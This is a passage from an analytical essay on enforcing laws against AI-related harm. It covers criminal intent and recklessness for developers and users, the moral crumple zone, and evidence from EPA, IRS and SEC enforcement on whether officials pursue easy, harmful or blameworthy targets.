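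Public agencies may escape fines altogether, because the AI Act lets each member state decide how far authorities can fine its public bodies. An unemployed person wrongly refused a benefit could therefore have a valid complaint against an agency that no one can fine.

In California, only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, so none are imposed if the attorney general decides not to sue. New York has dealt with part of the funding problem by making large developers pay for the office that oversees them. The FTC has money and lawyers but less relevant experience. One expert quoted by CyberScoop described regulating content moderation as hard work and "not something they're used to doing". Another warned that the large fines encourage platforms to take down anything someone reports. Platforms that did so would avoid penalties but would also remove lawful images that people had posted.

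### Harm that victims can see and prove

None of the four laws gives injured members of the public a new right to sue over a breach of these duties, and the RAISE Act expressly rules out such a right. Under the AI Act, anyone can complain to a national authority (see the text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*), but they cannot make it impose a fine. Lawsuits will therefore have to rely mostly on older law, such as negligence and consumer protection.

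They also need clients who know that something went wrong. In the billing example, each customer could find the extra $150 on a statement. Suppose instead that the company's software had quoted 40,000 customers $150 more than everyone else. The total loss would still be $6 million, and a class action could still make the small claims affordable, but few of those customers would have any reason to call a lawyer. Rejected job applicants who do suspect the software may also have to prove that they would otherwise have got the job.

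Incident reports will do little for people who are overcharged or unfairly rejected. SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), exempts the reports from the state's public records law and provides only for anonymised annual summaries. The incidents it covers mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, so these harms would not appear in the reports anyway.

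Private lawyers and elected officials are likely to compete for the same visible cases. Enforcement against hidden harm requires a regulator that can demand a company's records before any victim complains. For AI used in hiring and credit, the EU duties that would give regulators the most to check do not begin until December 2027.

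## The view that users deserve to be the main targets

The two forecasts concern what enforcers will do, but another position is that they should concentrate on users because users are the most to blame. Someone who clones a voice to rob a pensioner intends the theft, whereas the company that sold the software usually wanted only to sell a subscription. If this view is right, courts that convict many users and few institutions may simply be punishing the guilty.

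The argument assumes that users intend the harm and providers do not. It also assumes that intended harm deserves the heaviest punishment, and that people who contribute to a harm without intending it deserve little or none.

### Why criminal law looks for intent

A crime normally requires both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind. According to Just Security's guide, the state of mind prosecutors must prove depends on the defendant's role. The person who commits an offence must usually have acted *knowingly*, meaning they knew the facts that made the conduct criminal, though not necessarily the law. Someone who only helps must have wanted the crime to succeed, so developers are much harder to convict than users.

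There are good reasons to treat toolmakers differently from users. A conviction condemns someone as well as penalising them, and it seems unfair to condemn a toolmaker for what strangers chose to do with the tool. Such convictions could also drive useful products off the market. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the US Justice Department's criminal division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was speaking about digital assets but described the law as "technology neutral".

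Penalties for users can be severe. One person in Florida received 135 years in prison for possessing child sexual abuse material, some of it AI-generated, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026).

The argument is weaker for some users. A teenager may make a fake nude as a joke without grasping the damage, and a lawyer who files invented citations is often careless rather than dishonest. Even a user's complete guilt does not clear the provider, just as two burglars can both deserve the full sentence. Just Security compares the AI to a human accomplice, whose help would not reduce the main offender's guilt. But the main offender's guilt would not excuse the accomplice either.

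### One decision behind thousands of offences

Suppose 100,000 people each use an image service to make one illegal picture, and the company's managers had rejected a filter that would have blocked half of the pictures. The managers didn't intend any of the pictures, but their decision contributed to 50,000 of them. If deserved punishment were harm multiplied by blame, the managers as a group would deserve as much punishment as one user, even if they bore only one fifty-thousandth of a user's blame for each picture.

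A defender of the argument can deny that the managers' blame should be multiplied by the number of pictures. Each picture also required a user's free choice, and courts have often treated a second person's free and deliberate act as breaking the chain of causation. On a strict version of this reply, the managers are not to blame for any of the pictures, so the number makes no difference. This is easier to accept if the managers had no idea how people would use the service than if they had read thousands of complaints and decided the filter was too expensive.

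### When knowledge becomes recklessness

*Recklessness* lies between intending a harm and causing one by accident. The Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on, defines it as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

Knowingly endangering others can lead to very serious charges. Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs that killed a neighbour in the hallway of their apartment building in California. According to Just Security, the dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs in about 30 earlier incidents, and Knoller had ignored advice to muzzle them. Prosecutors charged her with murder and did not have to show that she wanted to kill. The state's Supreme Court ruled that the necessary malice could consist of "awareness of engaging in conduct that endangers the life of another".

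Indiana prosecutors were less successful against Ford, which they charged with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto fuel-tank fire. They argued that executives had known about the design flaw and put savings first, but the jury acquitted the company. Just Security concludes that an AI developer would probably have to ignore repeated, credible warnings of specific and serious harm, and refuse feasible safeguards, to face much risk of conviction.

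A large developer often knows about misuse only as a statistic. Suppose one answer in 100,000 helps someone plan violence, and a chatbot gives ten million answers a day. The company can expect about 100 dangerous answers a day but cannot predict which ones. Whether the risk counts as "substantial" could therefore depend on whether it is measured for each answer, where it is tiny, or for the whole service, where it is close to certain.

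Whether the risk is justifiable depends partly on the available safeguards. The company would find it hard to defend leaving out an inexpensive filter that would catch 90 of the 100 answers and block little else. It would have a better case if the filter would also block legitimate questions from thousands of novelists and nurses.

Recklessness is not enough to make a company an accomplice to a customer's crime. A Just Security guide contrasts the convictions over Backpage's prostitution ads with the failed case against FedEx over illegal online pharmacies. Backpage's staff rewrote ads to hide what they were selling and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. FedEx allegedly kept shipping after repeated official warnings, but it gave the pharmacies the same service as its other customers. The guide considers how detailed a company's help was, whether it mainly benefited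 criminals, and how far the company built its business around them. All three factors count against a developer that designs and advertises a "nudify" app for use on unsuspecting classmates, and the argument from blame does not protect it. They count much less against the maker of a general image generator.

The Supreme Court took a similar approach to civil copyright claims in March 2026. Cox, an internet provider, had received more than 163,000 notices about customers' infringement over two years, and a jury had ordered it to pay a billion dollars. Jones Day (2026) explains that the court reversed the verdict because knowing about the infringement was not enough to make Cox liable. Cox would have had to encourage infringement or provide a service with no substantial lawful use. The ruling does not govern criminal cases, but it would be odd for courts to convict an accomplice on weaker proof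 of intent than they require in a copyright suit.

Florida may test these limits. In April 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Investigators say the accused gunman had asked the chatbot about ammunition and where crowds would gather. State law treats anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as equally guilty, and Uthmeier said that ChatGPT would face a murder charge if it were a person. But the chatbot's answers do not show that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting. Fox Business' *Florida launches criminal probe into whether chatbot aided suspect* reports that officials also promised to examine who "should have done more", which sounds more like a test of negligence. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports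 that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three civil suits over the shooting, arguing that chatbots are not liable for criminal use of factual information.

In September Uthmeier proposed a law that would let prosecutors charge companies whose AI takes part in a crime. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office did not specify what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove. The law might add little if they still had to prove that the company wanted the crime to succeed. If they did not, a company could be convicted without the intent that the argument from blame requires.

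A bill in Tennessee would make it a felony to train a chatbot to provide emotional support or act as a companion, so a developer could be guilty before any user had come to harm. The National Law Review criticises the bill's terms as subjective and too broad.

### Harm that nobody intended

Suppose hiring software trained on a company's past decisions marks down people with gaps in their employment, and so rejects more women than men. The engineers wanted to reproduce the choices of experienced recruiters, the personnel manager wanted to save time, and the recruiters trusted the software's ranking. Thousands of women may have lost a fair chance at a job, although nobody meant to harm them.

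The argument from blame gives a plausible reason not to imprison any of these people, but no reason to let the company keep using the software or to leave the women uncompensated. Since 1971, US courts have let job applicants challenge tests that disproportionately exclude a racial group and are unrelated to the work, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The same principle covers sex. Intent therefore matters much less in civil enforcement, which is how most institutions would face a penalty. At most, the argument shows that users should be the main targets of criminal law.

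### The moral crumple zone

People may still look for someone to blame for an unintended harm, and the person nearest the machine is the easiest to see. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a human operator who takes the blame for a failure despite having had limited control over the system. Blaming the operator protects the technology and, by extension, its designers.

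One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot switched off and the computers stopped protecting the aircraft against a stall. A junior pilot pulled the nose up, although the remedy for a stall is to push it down. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and for a time they worked against each other. When the wings reached an extreme angle, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose set the warning off again. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

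American news reports focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the fact that Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish adds that automation had left the junior pilots with little practice flying by hand, while US aviation rules still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight.

The French courts took much longer to assign blame. In 2023 a lower court found that Airbus and Air France had made errors of "imprudence" but cleared them because it saw no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 an appeals court convicted both companies of manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). The court fined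 each company the maximum of €225,000, less than €1,000 per person killed, and both said they would appeal. The pilots had died in the crash, so prosecutors never had to choose between them and the companies.

Elish's article is about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, so the verdict does not refute it. Elish also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses and press reports blamed the computer rather than the technicians. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and investigators had spent months on the accidents before the public heard of them. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when an accident makes headlines immediately and they appear to have had a chance to prevent it.

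Uber's backup driver in Arizona fits that description. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. The driver was also at fault for watching a show, so the charge had some basis. But people are bad at taking over suddenly after watching a machine for a long time, and Elish questions whether Uber should have relied on anyone to do it.

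Employees who operate an AI system for an institution are not using it to pursue their own ends. A caseworker who follows a faulty fraud score intends no more harm than the agency that bought the software, and usually has less power to fix the software. The argument from blame therefore gives enforcers no reason to single out the caseworker.

### When the company pays and its executives escape

Critics of corporate enforcement complain that it spares individuals. In *Why Have No High-Level Executives Been Prosecuted?* (2014), Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, pointed out that prosecutors had convicted no senior executives over the 2008 financial crisis, though they had convicted more than 800 people after the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s.

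Rakoff blames this partly on a shift towards prosecuting companies. Prosecutors traditionally catch senior people by persuading a junior participant to cooperate and then working their way up. In a case against a company, they may instead wait months for the company's own lawyers to investigate and report that it made mistakes and intends to correct them. The two sides then sign a *deferred prosecution agreement*, in which prosecutors suspend criminal charges as long as the firm meets agreed conditions. If prosecutors stop there, the result is a *corporate-only action*, which sanctions the firm but none of its managers or employees.

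The Justice Department said it was difficult to prove what senior bankers had intended. Rakoff answered with *wilful blindness*, a doctrine that lets a jury infer knowledge when someone deliberately avoids finding out. The banks had filed a growing number of reports of suspected mortgage fraud. An executive who never asked why securities built on those mortgages kept their top ratings may have preferred not to know. Rakoff did not claim that any particular executive was guilty, and he called it "scapegoating" to prosecute executives for mere lack of caution.

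Rakoff also argues that prosecutors should not threaten to indict a company unless they can prove that one of its managers committed the crime, and asks why, if they can, they do not indict the manager. A 1909 Supreme Court decision described by Just Security makes this argument less decisive. Under that decision, a company can be criminally liable for what an employee does within the scope of the job and partly for the company's benefit. The employee whose crime makes the company guilty may therefore be quite junior, and indicting only that person could create another moral crumple zone.

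Rakoff's reasoning applies best to AI executives who deceive people themselves. If a chief executive avoids reading test results and then tells customers a product is safe, wilful blindness could help prove that the executive knew the statement was false. It would help much less if a customer used the product for fraud, because an executive can know about a customer's crime without wanting it to succeed. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) quotes Attorney General Uthmeier as saying "You can't lock up a company behind bars", and his office is also examining how much executives knew.

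### Low-level and powerful defendants

Rakoff and people who want to punish fraudulent users agree that criminal punishment should fall on individuals who meant to do wrong. Elish is concerned about individuals who had little control. All three positions allow for convicting Backpage's chief executive, who intended the crimes and ran the company, and none gives a good reason to hold a backup driver responsible for Uber's software.

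The dispute is therefore less about whether to target people or organisations than about whether to target low-level or powerful defendants. A fine paid by shareholders can leave powerful people unpunished, while a prison sentence for an executive can punish the person who made the decision. The argument from blame justifies bringing most cases against users only if enforcers have searched executives' messages for intent as thoroughly as users' prompts. Studies of environmental and tax enforcement offer some evidence on whether officials choose their targets by blame.

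## Easy cases or harmful ones: environmental and tax enforcement

The two forecasts and the argument from blame each assume that officials choose cases for a different reason: how easy a case is to win, how much it would achieve, or how blameworthy the defendant is. AI enforcement is too new to show which reason prevails, but American pollution and tax officials have faced similar choices for decades because there were far more violations than they could pursue.

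### How the EPA chooses between penalties

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can impose an administrative penalty itself, seek a larger one in civil court, or refer the case for criminal prosecution. Federal pollution laws typically apply to "any person". The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Federal Pollution Control Laws* explains that this can mean an individual, a company or a government body. Officials generally have to show only that a violation happened to get a civil penalty, but for most felonies they must also prove that the defendant acted knowingly. Polluters usually know what they are discharging, so the same conduct often qualifies for any of the three responses.

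Firestone, in *Enforcement of Pollution Laws and Regulations*, examined how the EPA made this choice in a random sample of 325 penalty cases under the main air, water and hazardous waste laws from fiscal years 1990 to 1997. Firestone scored each violation from 0, for faulty paperwork or labels, to 7, for a spill or similar release. The average score was 3.5 in administrative cases, 4.4 in civil court cases and 5.9 in criminal cases.

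A statistical model then estimated each factor's effect while holding the others constant. Organisations were more likely to face criminal action if the violation was serious, the substances were toxic, or the conduct was deliberate, such as dumping waste at night or falsifying records. Local income and unemployment did not significantly affect the choice between criminal and civil action. Firestone concluded that the EPA was mainly trying to reduce environmental harm.

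The size of the organisation mattered too. The table gives the model's estimates of the chance that an organisation already facing a penalty action would face a criminal one.

| Type of organisation | Before allowing for the violation | After allowing for the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Small firm | 8.7% | 6.8% |
| Medium firm | 4.7% | 6.5% |
| One of the 500 largest firms | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Government body | 1.0% | 1.1% |

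Small firms fared much worse than medium ones, but the difference almost disappears once the model accounts for toxicity, seriousness and deliberate conduct. The EPA was apparently responding to worse violations by small firms. Even with those controls, the 500 largest firms faced only half a small firm's risk of criminal action. Firestone suggests that it is harder to prove what a large company knew, and that its lawyers can sometimes prevent an indictment. The estimate for government bodies is less reliable, because only two in the sample faced criminal action.

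Larger firms' advantage also varied over time. Firestone found none between 1990 and 1993, but between 1994 and 1997 medium and large firms together had 76% lower odds of criminal action than small ones. Possible reasons include political pressure, new EPA policies that rewarded companies for checking their own compliance, and large firms' growing skill at hiding what they knew.

Individuals made up about 67% of the criminal defendants, although firms made up about 67% of all targets. These individuals were seldom powerful. In related research, Firestone found that people from small firms were seven times as likely to face a penalty action as people from large ones, and that the EPA did not pursue individuals from medium or large firms criminally. Deliberate conduct made criminal action against an individual more likely, but the seriousness of the violation and the toxicity of the pollutant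 had no significant effect. The EPA therefore seems to have chosen individuals based on blame and given more weight to harm when dealing with organisations.

### When companies report their own pollution

Firestone found no difference between small and large firms under the Clean Water Act. The Act requires a company to hold a permit that sets exact limits on its discharges, and to report its discharges every month. Officials can check the reports against the limits, and a company that has reported exceeding its limit will struggle to deny that it knew. The air and waste laws of the time gave officials no such routine record. Large firms' advantage may therefore have come partly from the difficulty of proving a case, which better records can reduce. The comparison between laws is tentative because only six of the 114 organisations in the air pollution cases faced criminal action.

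Good records do not guarantee that officials will act on them. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), a campaign group, reports that over the previous year only 2% of facilities with water violations faced any enforcement action from the EPA or a state, compared with 12% of facilities with air violations. Monthly reports probably reveal many small water violations that would go unnoticed in the air programme, and officials may reasonably ignore some of them, but that does not explain why 3,001 facilities had been in "significant noncompliance" with the Clean Water Act for at least three years.

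### What prosecutors charge

Since the 1980s, critics have accused environmental prosecutors of choosing easy targets. Some members of Congress complained that the Justice Department pursued small businesses too eagerly and was reluctant to charge major corporations and their executives. Defence lawyers worried that hazardous waste rules were so technical that honest people could become criminals by mistake.

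Brickey (2001), in *Charging Practices in Hazardous Waste Crime Prosecutions*, tested the second complaint against nearly 140 prosecutions over ten years. Prosecutors concentrated on businesses that ignored the regulatory system altogether or joined it but lied to the regulator. Most of the individual defendants held responsible positions and could have prevented the offence. Prosecutions of people who had innocently misread the rules were rare.

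Uhlmann (2014), in *Prosecutorial Discretion and Environmental Crime*, reached a similar result with more cases. Uhlmann had been a federal environmental prosecutor for 17 years and had argued that prosecutors should reserve criminal charges for cases with at least one of four aggravating factors. Uhlmann and 120 law students checked court documents for 864 defendants charged between 2005 and 2010 after EPA investigations.

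| Aggravating factor | Share of defendants |
|---|---|
| Repeated violations | 78% |
| Deceptive or misleading conduct | 63% |
| Operating outside the regulatory system | 33% |
| Significant harm to health or the environment | 17% |
| At least one of the four | 96% |

These figures count against the idea that prosecutors charge people over technicalities, but some of the definitions are broad. A violation counted as repeated if it lasted more than one day. The students normally assigned the same factors to every defendant in a case, so a low-level employee could count as deceptive because a manager had falsified the records.

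The definition of harm, however, was strict. A case usually had to involve a death or serious injury, dead animals, an evacuation or emergency response, a clean-up costing more than $100,000, or a charge of endangering people. Only 17 defendants had caused death or serious injury. If Uhlmann had included every case with potential contamination, the share would have risen to 73%.

The high rate of deception fits both the argument from blame and the forecast that enforcers prefer easy cases. Someone who falsifies a pollution record is more blameworthy than someone who misreads a gauge, and also easier to convict, because the false record helps prove what they knew. Prosecutors charged 170 of the 864 defendants under the general criminal code with making false statements. Uhlmann notes that judges are more familiar with such charges than with environmental ones.

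Harm is a weaker explanation for which cases prosecutors brought under the Clean Air Act. They concentrated on contractors who illegally removed asbestos from buildings without protecting workers or the public. Uhlmann asks whether the EPA should put more of its effort into refineries, factories and power plants, whose emissions may affect the health of many more people.

### Why charged cases are not enough

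None of this shows that aggravating factors caused prosecutors to bring charges. To find out, a researcher would need to know how often the same factors appeared in cases prosecutors turned down. Suppose two offices each learn of 1,000 violations and charge 50 of them.

| Invented figures | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations with an aggravating factor | 200 | 960 |
| Number of those charged | 48 | 48 |
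| Violations without one | 800 | 40 |
| Number of those charged | 2 | 2 |
| Share of charged cases with a factor | 96% | 96% |

Office A selects very carefully, charging 24% of the aggravated violations and 0.25% of the others. Office B charges 5% of each group, which is no more selective than choosing at random. A study of charged cases would find that 96% were aggravated in each office.

Uhlmann acknowledges this problem. Prosecutors do not publish the cases they decline, and civil settlements rarely record whether a company lied or caused serious harm. Uhlmann expects that many civil cases also involve significant harm and repeated violations. Even a complete list of prosecutions would therefore omit most of the relevant decisions. In 2010 prosecutors brought only 95 criminal cases, while the EPA issued 1,802 administrative penalty orders and the Justice Department filed 172 civil suits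 for the agency.

Larger collections of cases have the same limitation. EPA investigations led to about 2,800 prosecutions between 1983 and 2022. In the EPA region made up of Alaska, Idaho, Oregon and Washington, 42% of the 284 prosecutions concerned air pollution and 13% water pollution. Those shares do not show whether air polluters offended more often or were easier to catch.

Firestone avoided part of this problem by comparing criminal cases with civil and administrative ones. But the sample still began with penalty actions, so it left out every company that the EPA never caught, only warned or decided not to pursue, including any powerful enough to avoid action.

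### Where the EPA prosecutes

*Social factors shape federal environmental crime prosecution patterns in the USA* (Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares 732 criminal prosecutions between 2011 and 2020 with local social and environmental conditions. The cases came from only 432 of the country's 3,143 counties, according to Vestal's *EPA criminal sanctions align with area's wealth, not pollution*. A county in the 84th percentile for socioeconomic status had on average 24% more enforcement actions than one in the middle. The researchers found no link between prosecutions and air or water quality, and counties with better land quality had more prosecutions.

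This counts against the view that prosecutors focus on the most harmful cases. One of Vestal's explanations is that regulators increasingly focus on individuals and smaller companies, while the largest polluters use their legal resources to settle or avoid prosecution. Counties far from a criminal enforcement office also had fewer cases, so the cost of sending investigators may have influenced where they looked.

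The study cannot show that any particular prosecutor favoured rich areas. Pollution is a poor measure of crime because much of it is legal. A factory with a generous permit can legally pollute the air for years, and a contractor can commit a serious environmental crime in a county with clean air. The study makes no claim about how common environmental crime is in each county.

The county study and Firestone appear to conflict on wealth, since Firestone found that local income had no significant effect on the EPA's choice of penalty. They cover different decades, but they also measure different stages of enforcement. Wealth may affect which violations officials discover, for example because well-off residents complain more effectively, but not what happens afterwards. This explanation fits an earlier study that Firestone describes, which found that paper mills in the south-eastern United States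 were more likely to be inspected if they were in affluent communities, were in polluted areas or had broken the rules before.

Political interference can also remove a case before it enters the data. Redden and Asher-Schapiro (2026), in *Trump Administration Killed Criminal Investigation of GOP Senator’s Coal Companies*, report that prosecutors had been investigating possible water-pollution crimes by Southern Coal, a group of companies owned by Republican senator Jim Justice. Officials told the reporters that prosecutors thought they had a strong case. In spring 2026, the deputy attorney general's office told the prosecutors to stop.

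Firestone's measures of political influence, such as a state's seats on the congressional committees that control the EPA's budget, would not have captured such an order. We can't tell from one stopped investigation how often this happens. Federal environmental prosecutions are also falling overall. According to TRAC's *Environment Prosecutions for March 2026* (2026), the government reported 16 new prosecutions that month, and the number was down 43.6% from a year earlier.

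### An experiment with factory inspections

The clearest evidence that officials can choose the worst offenders comes from India. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator that covered 960 industrial plants. The researchers chose about half of the plants at random and doubled their rate of inspection. They also assigned the extra visits at random, so inspectors could not decide where those visits went.

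The plants with twice as many inspections complied only slightly more than the others. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves. Inspectors had evidently been using what they knew about the plants to decide where to go, and much of the extra inspection effort went to plants that needed it less.

The researchers then built a model of a regulator that has a rough idea of how much each plant pollutes and sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. They used the experiment to estimate how the regulator behaved. Half the plants would normally receive less than one inspection a year, while the ones the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In the model, inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

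That result is evidence against the idea that officials visit whichever plant is easiest. But the threefold difference comes from a simulation, and the experiment concerned inspections rather than penalties. All the targets were industrial plants, so inspectors never had to choose between a large company and an individual who would be much easier to punish. The researchers also found that the regulator had poor information and that better monitoring would reduce pollution further. Some of that information came from auditors whom the plants paid, an arrangement the same team tested in a separate experiment.

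### Why the IRS audits low-income claimants

Tax officials choose between people who are easy to examine and those who are hard to examine. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, carries out most of its audits by mail. Many of these audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supplements the wages of low- and middle-income workers, especially those with children. Someone who qualifies can receive more from the credit than they owe in tax.

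Software picks out returns that look doubtful, and the IRS writes to the claimant for proof, such as school or medical records showing that a child lived with them for more than half the year. It usually holds back the disputed money in the meantime. If the claimant does not reply, perhaps because they moved or do not understand the letter, the IRS can refuse the credit without speaking to them.

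An audit of a very rich person can involve partnerships, trusts and foreign accounts, and may occupy an experienced agent for months. In 2019 the head of the IRS told Congress that auditing claims for the earned income tax credit by mail was an efficient use of the agency's staff, and that it couldn't simply move those employees to complicated returns. An agency that has hired and trained people for easy cases will probably keep bringing those cases, even if its leaders would prefer harder ones.

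Official accounting adds to the pressure. US agencies have to estimate how much money they pay out by mistake, and tax credits paid in error count towards that total. Tax lost because a business owner hides income does not count, although it costs the government just as much.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith, Hertz and colleagues, 2023) estimated taxpayers' race from their names and neighbourhoods, because the IRS does not ask for it. Using about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for the 2014 tax year, the paper found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the earned income tax credit, so Black taxpayers' greater likelihood of claiming it does not fully explain the gap.

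Deliberate discrimination is an unlikely explanation, because the selection software did not use race. The researchers looked for other causes by simulating different ways of choosing returns. The IRS's random research audits made this possible, because they reveal errors among people its software would have ignored. In the simulations, choosing the returns with the most unpaid tax would not have led the IRS to audit Black taxpayers at higher rates.

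Other goals did tend to raise the audit rate of Black taxpayers. They included keeping down the share of audits that find nothing wrong, looking for wrongly claimed credits rather than all unpaid tax, and limiting audits of more complicated claims, such as those from people with business income. Each goal favours simple cases with a high chance of success.

The IRS acknowledged the disparity in 2023 and said it would substantially reduce mail audits of the credit. It had less reason to defend these audits than police would have to defend fraud arrests, because many errors come from confusing rules about which relative may claim a child.

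### The return on an audit

Audits of rich people cost more than other audits, but they can bring in more tax per dollar spent. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren, Sprung-Keyser and colleagues, 2023) compared what the IRS spent on audits with what it collected, using the agency's accounting data and records of individual audits. For returns from 2010 to 2014, an average dollar spent on audits initially brought in $2.17. It brought in $3.20 from people between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of income, and $6.30 from the top 0.1%.

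People also tend to pay more tax in the years after an audit. Using the random audits, the researchers estimated that this later revenue was at least three times what the audit itself raised. With the later revenue included, an additional dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of earners would bring in more than $12, compared with about $5 for the bottom half.

By the logic of Landes's model, an agency trying to maximize revenue would have moved enforcement money towards richer taxpayers until that gap closed. But the $5 return shows that easy cases can be worth bringing, and the shift would take time because the agency would need to train more specialists.

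The IRS also audits the richest people. It generally has three years to demand more tax, so audit rates for any year keep rising long after people file. By the agency's figures, it audited 11% of individual returns for 2019 that reported more than $10 million in income, and 8.8% of corporations with assets above $250 million. The rate for all individual returns in recent years has been about 0.4%. People who claim the credit are audited more often than most middle-income taxpayers, but far less often than multimillionaires.

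Large partnerships were much less likely to be audited. The IRS audited only 0.1% of those with assets above $10 million, even though investment funds and other wealthy businesses often use this structure. Tracing income through several layers of partners takes rare skills. In 2024 the agency planned to raise audit rates for the 2026 tax year to 1% for these partnerships, 16.5% for the richest individuals and 22.6% for the largest corporations. It then lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025, which makes those targets much harder to meet.

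Whether tax enforcement is skewed therefore depends on the benchmark. The richest individuals face the highest audit rates, but they still receive too little scrutiny when measured by the revenue an extra dollar spent on enforcement would produce.

### How AI cases compare

Misuse of a hosted AI service is much like a doubtful tax credit claim, because providers' reports can give the authorities a steady supply of easy cases. An office that trains its staff to process thousands of these reports may find, as the IRS did, that it can't quickly retrain them to investigate large companies.

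The similarity is weaker for serious crimes. Police who want to convict someone of making child abuse images need search warrants and forensic work on the suspect's devices, which cost far more than a letter. The offence is also much more serious than a mistake about where a child lived. Postal audits are a better guide to minor or careless misuse that an authority can punish through a simple civil procedure. An authority that judges itself by how rarely its cases fail will have an incentive to pursue users who do not answer.

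A small company that sells a "nudify" app resembles the businesses in Brickey that ignored the regulatory system. Its purpose is obvious, it causes visible harm, and it may have little money for lawyers. Enforcers could pursue it because it is easy to prosecute, harmful or blameworthy, so a case against it would be little evidence of which motive guides them.

A large developer's published safety framework is a little like a water permit, since officials can compare its commitments with what the company does. If managers reported that a model had passed a test when they knew it had failed, the false statement would help prove intent, as a falsified discharge report does. But California's SB 53 does not give officials anything as regular or precise as monthly discharge readings. The 48-hour limit for removing intimate images comes closer, since a missed deadline is easy to prove.

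Hiring and benefits software is more like a large partnership's tax return, because officials need specialists and internal records to examine it. Gujarat's inspectors had some idea of which plants were dirty before they arrived, whereas an AI regulator may know only which employers have attracted complaints. Judging by the American county study, more of those complaints will probably come from communities with the education and money to press them.

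The IRS itself deploys software to decide whose returns to examine. A parent who got an audit letter and had to send school records had no way to know that Black taxpayers were receiving such letters far more often than others. Researchers found the pattern only because the agency let them study its records on millions of people.

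## Whether size protects a defendant: securities and corporate-crime enforcement

In Firestone's pollution cases, the largest companies seemed to have an advantage over small ones. Brokerage cases allow a more detailed comparison, because the SEC can sanction the firm, its employees or both for the same misconduct.

### The same misconduct at big and small brokerages

The law professor Stavros Gadinis studied SEC actions against broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers and for themselves. He released the work as two drafts in 2009 and a journal article in 2012. The January 2009 draft, *Is Investor Protection the Top Priority of SEC Enforcement?*, covers all the actions from 1998, 2005, 2006 and the first four months of 2007, so the sample ends before the financial crisis.

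Gadinis (2012), in *Evidence from SEC Enforcement Against Broker-Dealers*, reports that 40% of the actions against big firms named only the firm and no individuals, compared with 10% for smaller firms. The other figures in the table are from a law firm's summary of the 2009 research, *Outcome of SEC Actions Appear to Favor Larger Broker-Dealers than Smaller Ones*.

| | Big firms | Smaller firms | Version |
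|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that sanctioned the firm and no individual | 40% | 10% | 2012 article |
| Chance that an employee facing SEC action had to go to court | 44% | 73% | 2009 draft |
| Defendants in administrative cases who received a permanent industry ban | 5% | 25% | 2009 draft |

The SEC could bring these cases in court or before an administrative judge. Court was worse for a broker because a court order was more likely to lead to a ban from the industry. Gadinis found that defendants from big firms were more likely to avoid court, and less likely to be banned in an administrative case, than those from smaller firms accused of the same type of violation with similar harm to investors.

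Fines were about the same for big and small firms, so the sanctions that differed were those that affect a person's career, which an employer cannot bear on an employee's behalf.

The gap in corporate-only actions is harder to interpret. At a brokerage with three employees, the person who broke the rules is often the owner, so sanctioning only the firm would be odd. At a bank with thousands of employees, the SEC has to work out who was responsible. Some of the gap between 10% and 40% would probably exist even if the SEC treated every firm alike.

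More recent evidence on individuals is thinner. Better Markets (2024), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, found that the SEC did not charge the individuals responsible in most of the cases highlighted in its fiscal 2023 enforcement report. Those cases are not a random sample. In 2025 the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, favoured lower penalties for companies. Better Markets (2025) replied that lower penalties make sense only if the agency also stops settling with large companies without pursuing the people who broke the law.

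### Waivers for large banks

A firm that settles a case over serious misconduct can automatically lose certain privileges, such as raising money in private markets or selling new securities without waiting for SEC approval. It can ask the SEC for a waiver.

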